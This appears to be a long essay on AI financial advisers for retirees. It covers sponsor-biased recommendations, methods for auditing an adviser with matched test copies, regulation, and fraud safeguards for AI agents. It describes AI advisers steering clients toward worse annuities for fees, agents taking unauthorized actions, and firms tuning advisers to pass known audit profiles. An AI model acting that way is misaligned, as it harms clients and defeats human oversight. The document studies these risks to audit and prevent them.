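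Payment works better when it depends on something a third party can check soon after the advice. A contract could require the firm to compensate clients for losses caused by factual errors, such as a wrong deadline for withdrawing a Social Security claim. The firm could also lose part of its fee whenever it recommended an annuity that paid less than an equivalent one available that day. Firms might respond by giving vaguer answers, so the contract would also have to require a clear recommendation when the client has supplied the necessary facts. These terms wouldn't reward good judgment about whether a client should buy an annuity at all. For that decision, a flat fee is probably the best available choice, because it at least doesn't depend on the answer.

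### Who pays for free access

OpenAI argues in *Testing ads in ChatGPT* that ads help pay for fast, reliable service on its free and low-cost plans. This argument is serious where retirees have no human adviser, because a free chatbot with an ad under its answer could easily do them more good than an ad-free service they won't pay for.

The argument supports showing ads beside the advice much better than it supports letting sponsors pay to influence the advice. A retiree who follows a sponsored recommendation into a worse annuity could lose thousands of dollars, far more than a chatbot subscription would cost. These losses would fall mainly on people with less money, since those who can afford a better plan don't see ads.

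ChatGPT's ads were bringing in revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year by the end of August, when the service had more than 1 billion weekly users, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). That is about a dollar per user per year. Revenue per user varies widely, because many users saw no ads and financial advertisers often pay more than others. Still, keeping ads out of conversations about claiming benefits, annuities and withdrawals would probably not endanger free access to the rest of the service.

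Financial firms can fund guidance without choosing its recommendations. Britain funds Pension Wise, a free and impartial service for people over 50, through levies on the financial industry. A similar levy could fund an AI adviser for retirees, and the amount each insurer paid would not depend on how the adviser ranked its products.

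## Auditing AI advisers

Clients need an auditor to check whether a firm has kept its promise not to let commissions influence its AI adviser's recommendations. The auditor has to compare the advice given to many clients instead of reading answers one at a time.

### What an audit has to find

An audit should look for wrong facts, poor fit to the client, commercial bias, and actions the client didn't authorize. An auditor can spot a wrong fact in a single answer. If an AI adviser tells a retiree that she has three years to withdraw a Social Security claim, anyone who knows the twelve-month limit can mark it wrong. A single case can also reveal an unauthorized action, if the auditor can compare what the client asked for with what the AI adviser did.

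Poor fit and commercial bias are harder to see. Suppose an adviser recommends an indexed annuity to a 66-year-old widow because it protects her from market losses. A reviewer might find nothing wrong with that. But her transcript would not show whether the adviser would have said the same to a widow who needed the money for rent, or whether it would have recommended an immediate annuity if the insurer had not been paying the firm.

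Ross and Lo say that a poor fit between advice and client is hard to detect by spot-checking, because each recommendation can be fluent and plausible. They want auditors to test how the advice changes with a client's circumstances, as well as how good it looks. Auditors can do this without knowing anyone's ideal portfolio.

### An audit of one firm

Suppose an auditor is examining a firm whose AI adviser sells immediate annuities from several insurers. One insurer pays a 65-year-old man $655 a month for $100,000, and another pays him $583. These were the highest and lowest offers in New York in October 2025. The insurers have equally good credit ratings and the annuities' other terms are identical, but the lower-paying insurer gives the firm an extra fee for each sale.

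1. The auditor writes down in advance what counts as a failure, so that she can't pick the most striking result afterward. Here it is a recommendation to buy the $583 annuity.
2. She builds profiles of retirees from survey data on real households, so that their ages, incomes and savings fit together. Some of them should buy an annuity, and others, such as a single man who is seriously ill, should not.
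3. She makes a near-copy of each profile with one important fact changed, such as whether the client rents. If the advice never changes, it doesn't fit the client.
4. The firm gives her two test copies of its adviser. One has the firm's real instructions and payments. In the other, every insurer pays the same and the instructions don't mention a sponsor. The model version, product list and prices are identical.
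5. She sends every profile to both copies on the same day, in random order, and repeats each request five times in new conversations. The repeats show how much the advice varies by chance.
6. She counts how often each copy recommends the $583 annuity, without knowing which copy gave which answer.
7. She works out how much lifetime income the extra bad recommendations would cost clients.

The worse annuity pays $864 a year less. For a man of average health, that loss is worth about $9,800 today, based on the survival odds and interest rates behind the 2024 money's worth figures. If the fee raises the share of bad recommendations from 10 to 15 percent, 50 more clients in every 1,000 receive one. Together they would lose about $490,000 if each invested $100,000 and followed the advice.

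The comparison can miss some kinds of bias. Removing the fee from the instructions doesn't remove a preference that the firm has trained into the model. If the best annuity on the market is missing from both copies' product lists, they will give the same wrong recommendation. The auditor also needs a product list from an independent source.

To test the agent's actions, she can give it dummy accounts and vague requests such as "Sort out my Social Security," then check whether it files or buys anything without approval. Even if she sees no unauthorized actions in 685 attempts, the true rate could be as high as 0.44 percent (3 divided by 685, a standard rule for 95 percent confidence). At that rate, an agent handling 100,000 requests would act without approval about 440 times.

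### How many profiles the audit needs

The simplest design gives each copy of the adviser its own group of profiles. The number needed in each group is

n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ = 0.10 is the rate of bad recommendations without the fee, p₂ = 0.15 is the rate with it, and p̄ = 0.125 is their average. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5 percent. The 0.84 gives the audit 80 percent power, so it would detect a real rise of this size four times in five. The two terms in the brackets come to 0.917 and 0.392. Squaring their sum gives 1.713, and dividing by 0.0025 gives about 685 profiles per group, or 1,370 in all.

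A smaller bias takes a much larger audit to detect, and a firm could profit from steering as few as 3 clients in every 100. To detect a rise from 10 to 13 percent, the auditor would need about 1,770 profiles per group. With 685 per group, she would detect the rise only about four times in ten.

She can usually manage with fewer profiles by sending the same ones to both copies, as in the steps above. Clients' health and savings then affect both copies alike, and the sample size depends on d, the share of profiles for which the two copies disagree:

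n = [1.96 × √d + 0.84 × √(d − 0.05²)]² ÷ 0.05²

| Profiles that switch to the worse annuity when the fee is on | Profiles that switch away from it | Profiles needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0% | 155 |
| 7% | 2% | 280 |
| 13.5% | 8.5% | 690 |

In the last row, the copies' answers to the same profile are unrelated, so matching saves no conversations, though it still halves the number of profiles she needs. She won't know which row applies, so she should first run a pilot with about 50 profiles.

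The McNemar test is the usual way to check whether disagreements within such pairs go more often in one direction than the other. It excludes every profile on which the copies agree. Maier and colleagues used it to check whether asking for a neutral table reduced sponsored flight recommendations. Of 1,000 matched pairs, 465 had the sponsored flight recommended only without the request, and 6 only with it. If the request had made no difference, the two numbers would have been about equal.

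An auditor learns more from adding profiles than from repeating requests for the same profile. If answers to the same profile have a correlation of 0.6, then 137 profiles run five times each, or 685 answers, provide only about as much information as 200 profiles run once each.

Even a clear result leaves the size of the loss uncertain. With 685 profiles per group, a measured rise of 5 points has a margin of error of about 3.5 points, so the loss per 1,000 clients could be anywhere from about $150,000 to $830,000.

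### Testing from outside and from inside

Researchers, journalists and regulators can test an AI adviser from outside by posing as clients, much as trained shoppers have tested human advisers. They see what real clients see, and the firm can't prepare a special version for them. But they can't remove the insurer's fee to see whether the advice changes. They could compare the advice before and after a sponsorship deal begins, but the firm may have changed other things at the same time.

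| Access | What it can prove | What it can't prove |
|---|---|---|
| Posing as clients | What the adviser recommends, and whether it responds to the client's facts | Why it favors a product |
| Instructions | That the firm told the model to favor a product | That the model obeyed, or that a model without such orders is unbiased |
| Revenue data | Which recommendations earn the firm more | That the money changed the advice |
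| Logs of real clients | What the adviser told them, what an agent did, and who may have lost money | What it would have done without the fee |
| Test copies with and without the fee | That the fee changes the advice | That the live adviser behaves like the copy |

An auditor with the firm's revenue data, copies of its AI adviser, and its logs can close most of the gaps. She can use the revenue data to choose which products to test, the copies to check whether payments affect the advice, and the logs to count how many clients were affected. She should also send some of the same profiles to the live service from ordinary accounts, to check that the firm gave her a faithful copy.

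### Updates, personalization and unreliable graders

Audit results go out of date when the model changes, which can happen without a change of name. The original flight tests implied that GPT-4o recommended the sponsored flight about 71 percent of the time. Maier and colleagues later measured 45 percent and suggest that OpenAI updated the model in between. An auditor should record the exact model version, and the firm should rerun a smaller set of matched profiles after each update to the model, its instructions or its product list.

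Personalization also makes auditing harder, because a test account with no history may get different advice than a retiree who has discussed her divorce and her fear of running out of money with the same system for a year. Auditors can give some test accounts a long history, but invented histories will miss much of what real clients say. Bakshi and colleagues similarly criticize firms that test with fixed personas, because these firms never see how the advice changes when a real person answers the same question differently.

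Many audits also use a second language model to grade the answers, and the flight results depended heavily on the choice of grader. If a grader catches 90 percent of bad recommendations and wrongly flags 10 percent of good ones, a true rise in bad recommendations from 10 to 15 percent would look like a rise from 18 to 22 percent. The auditor would then need about 1,570 profiles per group instead of 685. She can avoid most of this grading error by having the adviser record its chosen product in a fixed field that ordinary code can read. People should still check a sample of the conversations, because the text might promote one annuity while the field names another.

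Small mistakes in an audit's setup can distort the results more than a mediocre grader does. When Maier and colleagues first tried to repeat the flight tests, they set one grader's output limit so low that it used the whole allowance on hidden reasoning and returned no answer. The measured rate of sponsored recommendations was 4.7 percent instead of roughly 65. In another case, the grader had access to the tested model's private reasoning and counted the word "sponsoring" there as disclosure to the user. The share of answers that hid the sponsorship appeared to be 3 percent, while the original study had found about 96. Neither mistake was visible from the written description of the method, so Maier and colleagues argue that researchers should also publish their working code.

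### What regulators do

The SEC examined robo-advisers before language models were widely used. In November 2021 its staff published a risk alert, *Observations from Examinations of Advisers that Provide Electronic Investment Advice*. Almost every firm examined had received a deficiency letter listing problems to correct, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC warns of widespread issues with robo-advice* (2021). The staff criticized how firms managed portfolios and disclosed conflicts of interest, and treated risk questionnaires as a major concern. According to the National Law Review, some firms improperly restricted clients' withdrawals of cash or securities, and the staff's suggested remedies included testing advice software periodically.

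The SEC's current examination priorities, announced on October 23, include conflicts of interest and the protection of ordinary investors (SEC, 2026). *SEC’s 2027 exam priorities put RIA conflicts and cyber risks in focus* (Almazora, 2026) explains that examiners will check whether an investment's costs, including the cost of getting out, fit the client, and that they will look closely at some types of annuity and at recommendations to older people. These priorities also apply when software gives the advice.

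The parts of the SEC's 2027 exam priorities about AI, which the agency now calls "super intelligence" because of an executive order, are less relevant to retirees. The previous year's priorities emphasized whether firms described their AI accurately. The new ones put more weight on AI-enabled threats such as deepfakes, according to Hunter (2026) in *Six Takeaways From the SEC’s 2027 Exam Priorities*. Hunter adds that examiners plan to use AI themselves, which could help them search millions of conversations for patterns that a person would miss.

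The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees about 3,200 brokerage firms, has written more about agents. In January 2026 its executive vice president, Greg Ruppert, warned that agents might exceed the authority a user meant to give them and that their reasoning can be hard to trace (Ruppert, in *Emerging Trend in GenAI*). FINRA's latest oversight report, published on December 7, says a quarter of member firms have reported using generative AI, twice the share a year earlier. It suggests that firms keep detailed activity logs, establish clear authority to shut an agent down, and give agents no access to trading, payment or account-modification systems (Almazora, 2026, in *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny*). A broker that followed the last suggestion could let an agent prepare Paul's annuity purchase but not complete it.

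Britain's FCA mostly applies its existing rules to AI. Its Consumer Duty, in force since 2023, requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers and to monitor whether customers get them. The duty comes closer to requiring an audit than anything in the American rules. The FCA also runs AI Live Testing, a voluntary program in which it helps firms try out AI services.

| Regulator | Binding on the firms it oversees | Guidance or voluntary |
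|---|---|---|
| SEC | Fiduciary duty, Regulation Best Interest, record-keeping rules | Examination priorities, risk alerts |
| FINRA | Rules on supervision, communications and records | Oversight reports, Ruppert's post on agents |
| FCA | Consumer Duty, suitability rules | AI Live Testing, the Mills review |

The SEC's *Fiscal Year 2026 Examination Priorities* (2026) states that it has "no legal force or effect," and Ruppert's post also creates no new requirements. Firms still have reason to pay attention, because SEC examiners can refer their findings to the enforcement division. But that division brought fewer cases in fiscal 2026, 348 in all, according to WilmerHale's *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026).

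None of these regulators specifically requires a firm to compare its adviser's recommendations with and without a sponsor's payment. *AI compliance testing surges as SEC steps up scrutiny of advisers* (Almazora, 2026) reports a survey in which 85 percent of respondents called AI their top compliance concern. Yet few firms have clear policies on human oversight, according to *5 AI-related steps to take before the SEC examiner knocks* (Shaw, 2026). Most sales of plain fixed annuities, and probably general chatbots, fall outside SEC and FINRA examinations.

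### What records to keep

American investment advisers must generally keep written communications about their recommendations for five years, and brokers must keep business communications for at least three. These periods are too short for irreversible decisions, so firms should keep communications about those decisions for as long as the client owns the product and for several years afterward.

Auditors need more than a transcript to reconstruct what happened, so the firm should also store the model version, its instructions, the products and prices it had access to, what each insurer was paying that day, every action an agent took, and the client's approvals. An auditor could then rerun the client's conversation with the insurers' payments removed and see whether the recommendation changed. These records will contain details of the client's health and family, so auditors should normally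 work from copies without names or account numbers.

### Who should audit and what to publish

An auditor whom the firm chooses and pays has a conflict of interest, because she may lose the next contract if her report is harsh. The economist Esther Duflo and colleagues tested a remedy with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. They assigned auditors to factories at random, paid the auditors from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. The auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories polluted less.

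Regulators could assign each AI adviser an auditor from an approved list and pay the auditor a fixed fee from an industry levy. Firms that earn more from AI-assisted sales would pay more into the levy. Firms would still run their own tests after updates, which happen too often for an outside auditor to check each one.

The auditor should publish the model version and dates, the rates of bad recommendations with and without payments, the margin of error, the average loss in dollars, and the code. Bakshi and colleagues released their code and all 77,014 model replies, which lets others look for mistakes. An auditor who runs regular audits can't publish everything immediately, because a firm could tune its adviser to do well on the known profiles. She could withhold the current profiles until she replaces them.

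### When a firm should repair or repay

A firm should suspend an agent's access to accounts the same day it learns of any unauthorized transaction, then reverse the transaction where possible and cover the client's loss. If an adviser makes a factual error, the firm should correct the adviser and use its logs to find and contact everyone who received the wrong answer.

A firm that fails the audit for commercial bias should get a second test, with new profiles, before any penalty, because about five in 200 unbiased firms would seem to favor their sponsors by chance. If it fails again, it should have to equalize or give up the payments, and pass another audit before it resumes recommending the product.

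Deciding whom to repay is harder. If the rate of bad recommendations rose from 10 to 15 percent, the fee caused only a third of them, and no one can be sure which third. Rerunning the stored conversations would help, but the adviser's answers also vary by chance. The firm should compensate every client who bought the worse annuity on its adviser's recommendation, unless it can show that the client had a good reason to prefer that annuity. Even the clients whom the fee didn't affect received bad advice.

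### The cost to small firms

Small firms can fairly object that an audit needs as many profiles for a business with 50 clients as for one with 50,000. With 280 profiles, two copies and five runs each, the 2,800 conversations would cost only $280 at 10 cents each. But if an auditor spent 100 hours preparing the test and 23 hours reading a tenth of the transcripts, at $150 an hour, the labor would cost about $18,500. A firm that earned $30,000 a year from annuity commissions could not afford that.

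But few such firms would build their own AI adviser. If 200 of them used the same vendor's tool and split the cost of one audit, each would pay less than $100. An audit of the standard tool would not catch a bias that a firm had added, so the vendor could also include an automatic comparison that each firm had to run whenever it changed its instructions, product list or payments. A firm whose revenue records showed no payments from product sellers could skip the test for commercial bias but would still have to test for wrong facts and poor fit.

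Exempting small firms altogether would be simpler, but it would give large sellers a reason to route their sales through them.

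## Protecting older users who are vulnerable

An AI adviser can pass an audit and still fail a client who can't follow its explanations or who is relaying a thief's instructions. Both problems become more common with age, but age is a poor predictor of how well any one person manages money.

### How financial skill changes with age

In *The Age of Reason* (2009), Agarwal, Driscoll and colleagues studied ten kinds of borrowing decision by Americans with good credit. On average, people paid the least in fees and interest at about 53. The researchers' main explanation is that experience grows with age while the ability to reason through new problems declines.

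Young borrowers sometimes did worse than older ones. Compared with a 50-year-old, a 70-year-old was 16 percentage points more likely to misjudge the value of their house by enough to change the interest rate on a home equity loan, and a 20-year-old was 35 points more likely. But the young have decades to recover, while few retirees can go back to work. The study compared people of different ages rather than following the same people over time, and it covered debts, not annuities or withdrawals.

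Finke, Howe and Huston found in *Old Age and the Decline in Financial Literacy* that knowledge of basic financial concepts falls steadily after 60, while people's confidence in their decisions does not. Accounts differ on the size of the fall. The trade magazine Financial Advisor puts it at about 1 percent a year, which would be less than a fifth between 65 and 85, while a Newswise press release says average scores halved between those ages. The FINRA Foundation's *Does Overconfidence Increase Financial Risk Taking in Older Age?* cites some other research suggesting that financial knowledge holds up in old age. If confidence does outlast knowledge, an AI adviser can't count on clients to ask for more help when they start to need it.

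Dementia can affect people's finances years before a doctor diagnoses it. *Financial Presentation of Alzheimer Disease and Related Dementias* (Nicholas, Langa and colleagues, 2020) linked credit records to Medicare claims for 81,364 people living alone. Six years before their diagnosis, 7.7 percent of those who developed dementia were behind on a payment, compared with 7.3 percent of similar people who did not. Just after diagnosis, the figures were 7.9 and 6.9 percent. People who later developed arthritis, glaucoma or a hip fracture showed no such early rise.

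In *The financial consequences of undiagnosed memory disorders*, Gresenz, Mitchell and colleagues (2025) used better-matched records for 2.4 million people, including couples. For people living alone, they found effects before diagnosis that were two to three times as large. Across all households, the chance of a missed payment one year before diagnosis was 1.5 percentage points higher than normal, an increase of about a fifth.

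Living with a spouse gave only partial protection. Nicholas and colleagues cite research showing that 80 percent of the main financial decision-makers in couples keep that role after a cognitive decline consistent with dementia. Paul could therefore go on instructing an AI agent for years after Denise should have taken over.

Older people vary widely around these averages. Agarwal and colleagues cite dementia rates of 3.3 percent at ages 70 to 74, 12.8 percent at 80 to 84, and 30.1 percent from 85 on. Even counting milder cognitive impairment, about half of people in their eighties are unaffected. An 85-year-old retired accountant may understand an annuity contract better than most 50-year-olds.

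### Bereavement, isolation and reliance on others

Older people with sharp memories can still be vulnerable. A widow whose husband handled their money may have to deal with survivor benefits, an insurance payout and his retirement account within a few months of his death. If she lives alone, she may have nobody to tell about a strange phone call. Someone with poor hearing could mishear $50,000 as $15,000, and someone with poor sight could miss the label on an ad. A written copy or larger text may solve these last two problems, so an AI adviser should ask how a client prefers to receive information.

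Reliance on a relative is harder to deal with, because the relative who helps may also be exploiting the user. Suppose a son looks after his mother's accounts on her tablet and asks her AI adviser how she could free up $60,000. The adviser can't tell who is typing, so it might plan a withdrawal that pays off the son's debts. It should ask who will receive the money, then confirm the answer separately with the mother. Nicholas and colleagues cite estimates that between 3 and 14 percent of older adults suffer financial exploitation each year.

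### What older Americans lose to fraud

People aged 60 and over reported losing $7.748 billion to internet crime in 2025, 59 percent more than in 2024, according to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026). They filed 201,266 complaints, and the average loss was $38,500. About 6 percent of them lost more than $100,000, and these large losses pull the average up.

| Type of fraud, victims aged 60 and over | Complaints in 2025 | Losses in 2024 | Losses in 2025 |
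|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | 16,926 | $1.83 billion | $3.52 billion |
| Fake technical or customer support | 21,333 | $982 million | $1.04 billion |
| Romance and false friendship | 10,188 | $389 million | $584 million |
| Impersonating the government | 8,628 | $208 million | $413 million |
| Any type in which the victim mentioned AI | 3,143 | Not recorded | $352 million |

The last row overlaps with the others. AARP's *New FBI Report* (2026) adds that people aged 50 and over told the Federal Trade Commission they had lost $4.3 billion. The two agencies' figures also overlap, so adding them together would count some losses twice, and both leave out the many victims who never report a fraud.

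Criminals can use AI to clone a grandchild's voice and phone for help. Victims of all ages reported losing just over $5 million to such "distress" calls, compared with $632 million to investment scams involving AI. Investment scammers may use fake videos of celebrities or software that writes thousands of different conversations. The FBI believes many victims don't realize how much AI was involved. But when a victim does mention AI, the scam might still have worked without it.

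Stolen money is hard to recover. In 2025, the FBI tried to freeze transfers in 642 cases with victims aged 60 or over and froze $33 million, about half the money involved. That is less than 0.5% of what this age group reported losing.

A warning before the money leaves can do more. The FBI contacted 3,780 victims of cryptocurrency investment fraud in 2025 and found that 78 percent did not know they were being cheated. The agency stopped one man from cashing out $750,000 of his 401(k). If an AI agent had only asked such a man whether he was sure, he would probably have said yes and meant it.

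### How older people use and judge AI advice

Few older people use chatbots heavily. Pew Research Center's *How opinions and use of AI differ by age* (2026) reports that 7 percent of Americans aged 65 and over use chatbots daily, and 6 percent feel very or extremely confident using them. Of that age group, 11 percent have used a chatbot for medical advice, but Pew's published list of uses doesn't include advice on money. Eight in ten people over 50 have used some form of AI, according to the Massachusetts Healthy Aging Collaborative's *AARP Research Explores AI Awareness and Usage Among Older Adults* (2026), but this broader measure could include tools that don't discuss pensions.

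In the spring 2026 Gallup poll, reported by Sentinel Colorado, about three in ten adults had at least some confidence in AI's financial expertise, compared with about eight in ten for human advisers. Three percent had a great deal of confidence in AI. These poll responses may not predict how people act after reading a fluent, personal answer from an AI.

The experiments in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) suggest that people need to see results before they learn to discount a bad adviser. When participants found out after each question whether the AI had been right, they relied less on an unhelpful model. Without that feedback, they made no significant adjustment. By the last rounds, the AI was changing the minds of unsure participants 89 percent of the time and of confident ones 44 percent of the time. A retiree who asks about claiming benefits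 or buying annuities gets no such feedback, because the results arrive decades later. The published findings don't separate older participants from younger ones.

Two studies that looked at age had opposing results. In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults*, Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues (2026) used two dilemmas to ask 56 students and 74 people aged 65 to 83 in Japan whether it was right to sacrifice one person to save five. ChatGPT then argued against each person's answer. About a third of participants reversed their judgment, and the older group tended to do so more often. In one of the dilemmas, older people with lower scores on cognitive tests were more likely to side with ChatGPT. Participants who doubted their first answer were more likely to change it, but trust in AI made no difference.

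*When AI Persuades* (2026) instead measured how much people trusted AI answers that came with misleading explanations. People over 65 were the most skeptical of these explanations, though the study included few of them. Both this result and the Japanese one could be correct, because misleading explanations contain errors, while moral dilemmas have no right answer. Older people may notice errors when they know the subject and give way when they feel unsure. Many retirees feel unsure about annuities, so the Japanese result is more worrying here.

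Neither study involved money, and research on financial advice tends to involve younger people. *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice* (2026), for example, had 285 participants with an average age of 40. No published experiment seems to show how often retirees check an AI adviser's answer, what makes them check, or whether people with early dementia follow AI advice more readily than others.

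Simulated retirees can't fill this gap. In *From Demographics to Survey Anchors*, Garzón, Baron and colleagues (2026) had a language model play Europeans over 50 and compared its answers with the real people's. When the model had only facts such as age, income and education, its answers clustered around the average, and it got more financial questions right than the real people did. A firm that tested its AI adviser on simulated clients like these would miss the confused clients it most needs to find.

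### Legal protections and how far they reach

Since 2018, FINRA has required brokers to make a reasonable effort to get the name of a trusted contact for each ordinary client. The contact is an adult whom the broker may call if it suspects exploitation or can't reach the client. The contact gains no power over the account, and the client may decline to name anyone.

FINRA also lets brokers delay a withdrawal or trade if they reasonably suspect exploitation of a client who is 65 or over, or of a younger adult whose impairment leaves them unable to protect themselves. As amended in 2022, the rule allows an initial hold of up to 15 business days. The firm can add 10 more if its own review supports the suspicion, and another 30 if it has reported the case to a state authority or a court. It must notify the trusted contact within two business days, unless it suspects that person. Holds are optional,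 and an unwise purchase alone doesn't justify one. Many states have similar laws, some of which cover banks.

Staff may also fear being sued for breaching a client's privacy. The Senior Safe Act of 2018 protects banks, brokers, investment advisers and insurers from liability when they report suspected exploitation of someone aged 65 or over, if they have trained their staff and report in good faith and with reasonable care. The Act does not require them to report, and it does not itself stop a payment.

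With a durable power of attorney, Denise could choose someone to manage her money after she loses the ability to do it herself. She has to sign it while she still understands it. That person would owe her a fiduciary duty, but usually nobody checks how they spend her money. The Social Security Administration doesn't accept a power of attorney. It appoints its own "representative payee" for people who can't manage their benefits, though people can tell it in advance whom they would prefer. An AI agent that changed a Social Security claim on the instructions of someone with only a power of attorney would be acting without authority.

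Britain's Consumer Duty puts more of the burden on firms, which must avoid causing foreseeable harm. Under the FCA's 2021 guidance on vulnerable customers, firms should consider poor health, events such as bereavement, low financial resilience, and limited knowledge or skills. By these criteria, a newly widowed woman of 60 would count as potentially vulnerable, while a healthy, well-informed man of 85 might not. Since October 2024, British banks have been able to delay suspicious payments for up to four business days, and they have generally had to reimburse customers whom criminals trick into sending money, up to £85,000. The reimbursement requirement gives banks a financial reason to look for fraud.

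| Protection | What it does | Whether it reaches a general chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted contact | Gives a broker someone to call | No |
| Temporary hold | Lets a broker delay a suspicious withdrawal or trade | No, though a broker could stop a payment that a chatbot had suggested |
| Senior Safe Act | Shields financial firms that report exploitation | No |
| Power of attorney | Lets a chosen person act for the client | The chatbot's developer has no general duty to ask who is giving instructions |
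| Consumer Duty and FCA guidance | Requires firms to avoid foreseeable harm and consider vulnerability | Only if an FCA-authorized firm offers it as part of its regulated business |

American protections mostly apply at the firms that hold a client's money, which leaves a gap in the weeks when a retiree is talking to a chatbot and deciding what to do. By the time she instructs her broker, she may have a convincing explanation for her decision.

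### One annuity exchange through six safeguards

An AI agent can close part of that gap because it handles both the conversation and the transaction. Ruth, a hypothetical 79-year-old widow, lives alone and has poor hearing. Her husband left her an annuity worth $150,000 that guarantees her $11,000 a year for life. A man phones and says that her insurer is closing the annuity and that she must move the money to another company by Friday. She tells her AI agent to make the exchange and types in the details he gave her.

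The agent should begin with a plain summary in large type on one screen. Leaving the old annuity would cost her a 3 percent surrender charge, or $4,500. The new one would pay $9,000 a year instead of $11,000, and she would face charges for withdrawing most of her money until she was 89. The agent should then ask her to explain in her own words what she would give up, not just click a button.

Ruth has set a **spending limit** of $1,000 a week. An exchange sends the money straight from one insurer to another, so an agent that counted only payments from her bank account would let it through. The limit should cover the value of anything the agent moves or gives up on her behalf. It should also apply to the week's total, or a thief could get around it by having her send $900 at a time.

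Any irreversible step above the limit triggers a seven-day **waiting period**, so the caller's deadline passes before anything happens. He may tell her to turn the waiting period off, so a change that loosens her safeguards should also wait seven days before taking effect, while one that tightens them should apply immediately.

During that week the agent seeks confirmation through a second channel. It calls the insurer on the number printed on an old statement, not one the caller gave, and asks whether the annuity is closing. It also asks Ruth to confirm the exchange by some route other than the device she used to request it, because a thief who controls her phone could answer a text message. A familiar voice is also weak evidence now that software can copy one. Given her hearing, a letter would suit her better than a call.

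The agent then alerts a person Ruth has named, in this case her sister. It should tell her sister only that a large exchange is waiting and how to reach Ruth, without revealing Ruth's balances. Her sister can extend the wait by a week but can't approve the exchange or redirect the money. If her sister had proposed the exchange, the agent should instead alert a second person on Ruth's list or a member of staff.

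Ruth also needs to be able to reach a person at the firm that runs the agent. That person should have the power to keep the exchange on hold and report a suspected crime, and should earn nothing from the sale. If Ruth needed money urgently for a care home deposit, the same person could check the home's bank details and release the payment early.

Suppose the insurer replies that it isn't closing anything, and the new company turns out not to exist. The agent should cancel the exchange, save the caller's details and help Ruth report him. It should also warn her about strangers who offer to recover lost money, because the FBI finds that criminals use such offers to target fraud victims again.

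The caller might instead be a licensed agent selling a real annuity for a 7 percent commission, about $10,000. He has lied to Ruth about her insurer, and she could report that to the state, but he isn't trying to steal her savings. The waiting period and the call to her insurer would expose the lie, and the summary would show her what the exchange costs. If she still wanted the exchange and could explain why, the AI agent should carry it out and tell her when the free-look period ends.

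Delay costs little by comparison. If Ruth's $150,000 would otherwise earn 4 percent a year, a week without interest would cost her about $115. The wait would pay for itself if it prevented the loss of the whole sum in one such exchange out of 1,300. A patient criminal could still coach a victim through all six safeguards. Nobody has yet published a test of them on retirees who use AI agents, so we don't know how often they would stop a theft.

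### Protection without taking control away

Many older people would resent these checks, some with good reason. A man who has managed his own investments for fifty years may find it humiliating that his sister is notified of a large purchase. Applying the rules only to people over 80 would single out many who need no help and miss a grieving widow of 62 who does. A fairer approach is to base the safeguards on the size of a transaction and how hard it is to reverse, and to turn them on by default for clients of every age.

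Clients should be able to adjust these defaults while they are well. An advance directive lets people decide now what should happen if their judgment fails later. It is one of nine policy options that Agarwal and colleagues discuss without endorsing any. Ruth might ask for a longer wait from age 85, or choose who should take over and what evidence that person would need. Following such instructions respects her wishes better than relying on a stranger's later guess about her competence.

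Software could also look for signs of decline. Gresenz and colleagues suggest that changes in financial behavior could help identify people at risk of dementia, and an AI adviser could analyze conversations as well as payments. Missed payments alone are a very weak signal, however. The figures from Gresenz and colleagues imply that about 9.2 percent of people a year away from a diagnosis have a missed payment, compared with 7.7 percent normally. If 50 of a firm's 1,000 older clients were a year away from a diagnosis, an alert for every missed payment would flag about 78 clients, and only about 5 of them would be among the 50. Repeated questions or muddled instructions might be more revealing, but they might also come from a client who is tired, deaf or new to the software.

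Signs of confusion that are too weak to help a doctor may still help a firm sell its products. A firm that wanted to sell more indexed annuities could have its AI adviser bring them up when a client seemed confused, and clients often fail to notice AI persuasion even when they are thinking clearly. An insurer could use the same signs to refuse a client long-term care cover. American medical privacy law would seldom prevent these uses, because it mainly binds health care providers, health insurers and the companies that work for them.

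Firms should be allowed to use signs of cognitive decline to slow a transaction, simplify an explanation or offer a human adviser, but not to market, price or recommend products. They should keep this data out of sales systems and delete it after a short period. An auditor could check whether signs of decline affect the products or prices a client is offered by comparing conversations that differ only in whether the client repeats herself.

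If an AI adviser notices a lasting change in a client, it should talk to her about it before telling anyone else, unless she has already agreed to something different. It could tell Ruth that she has asked about the same bill four times this week and ask whether she would like her sister's help, without suggesting a diagnosis. She might accept, or she might explain that the company keeps sending her the wrong bill.
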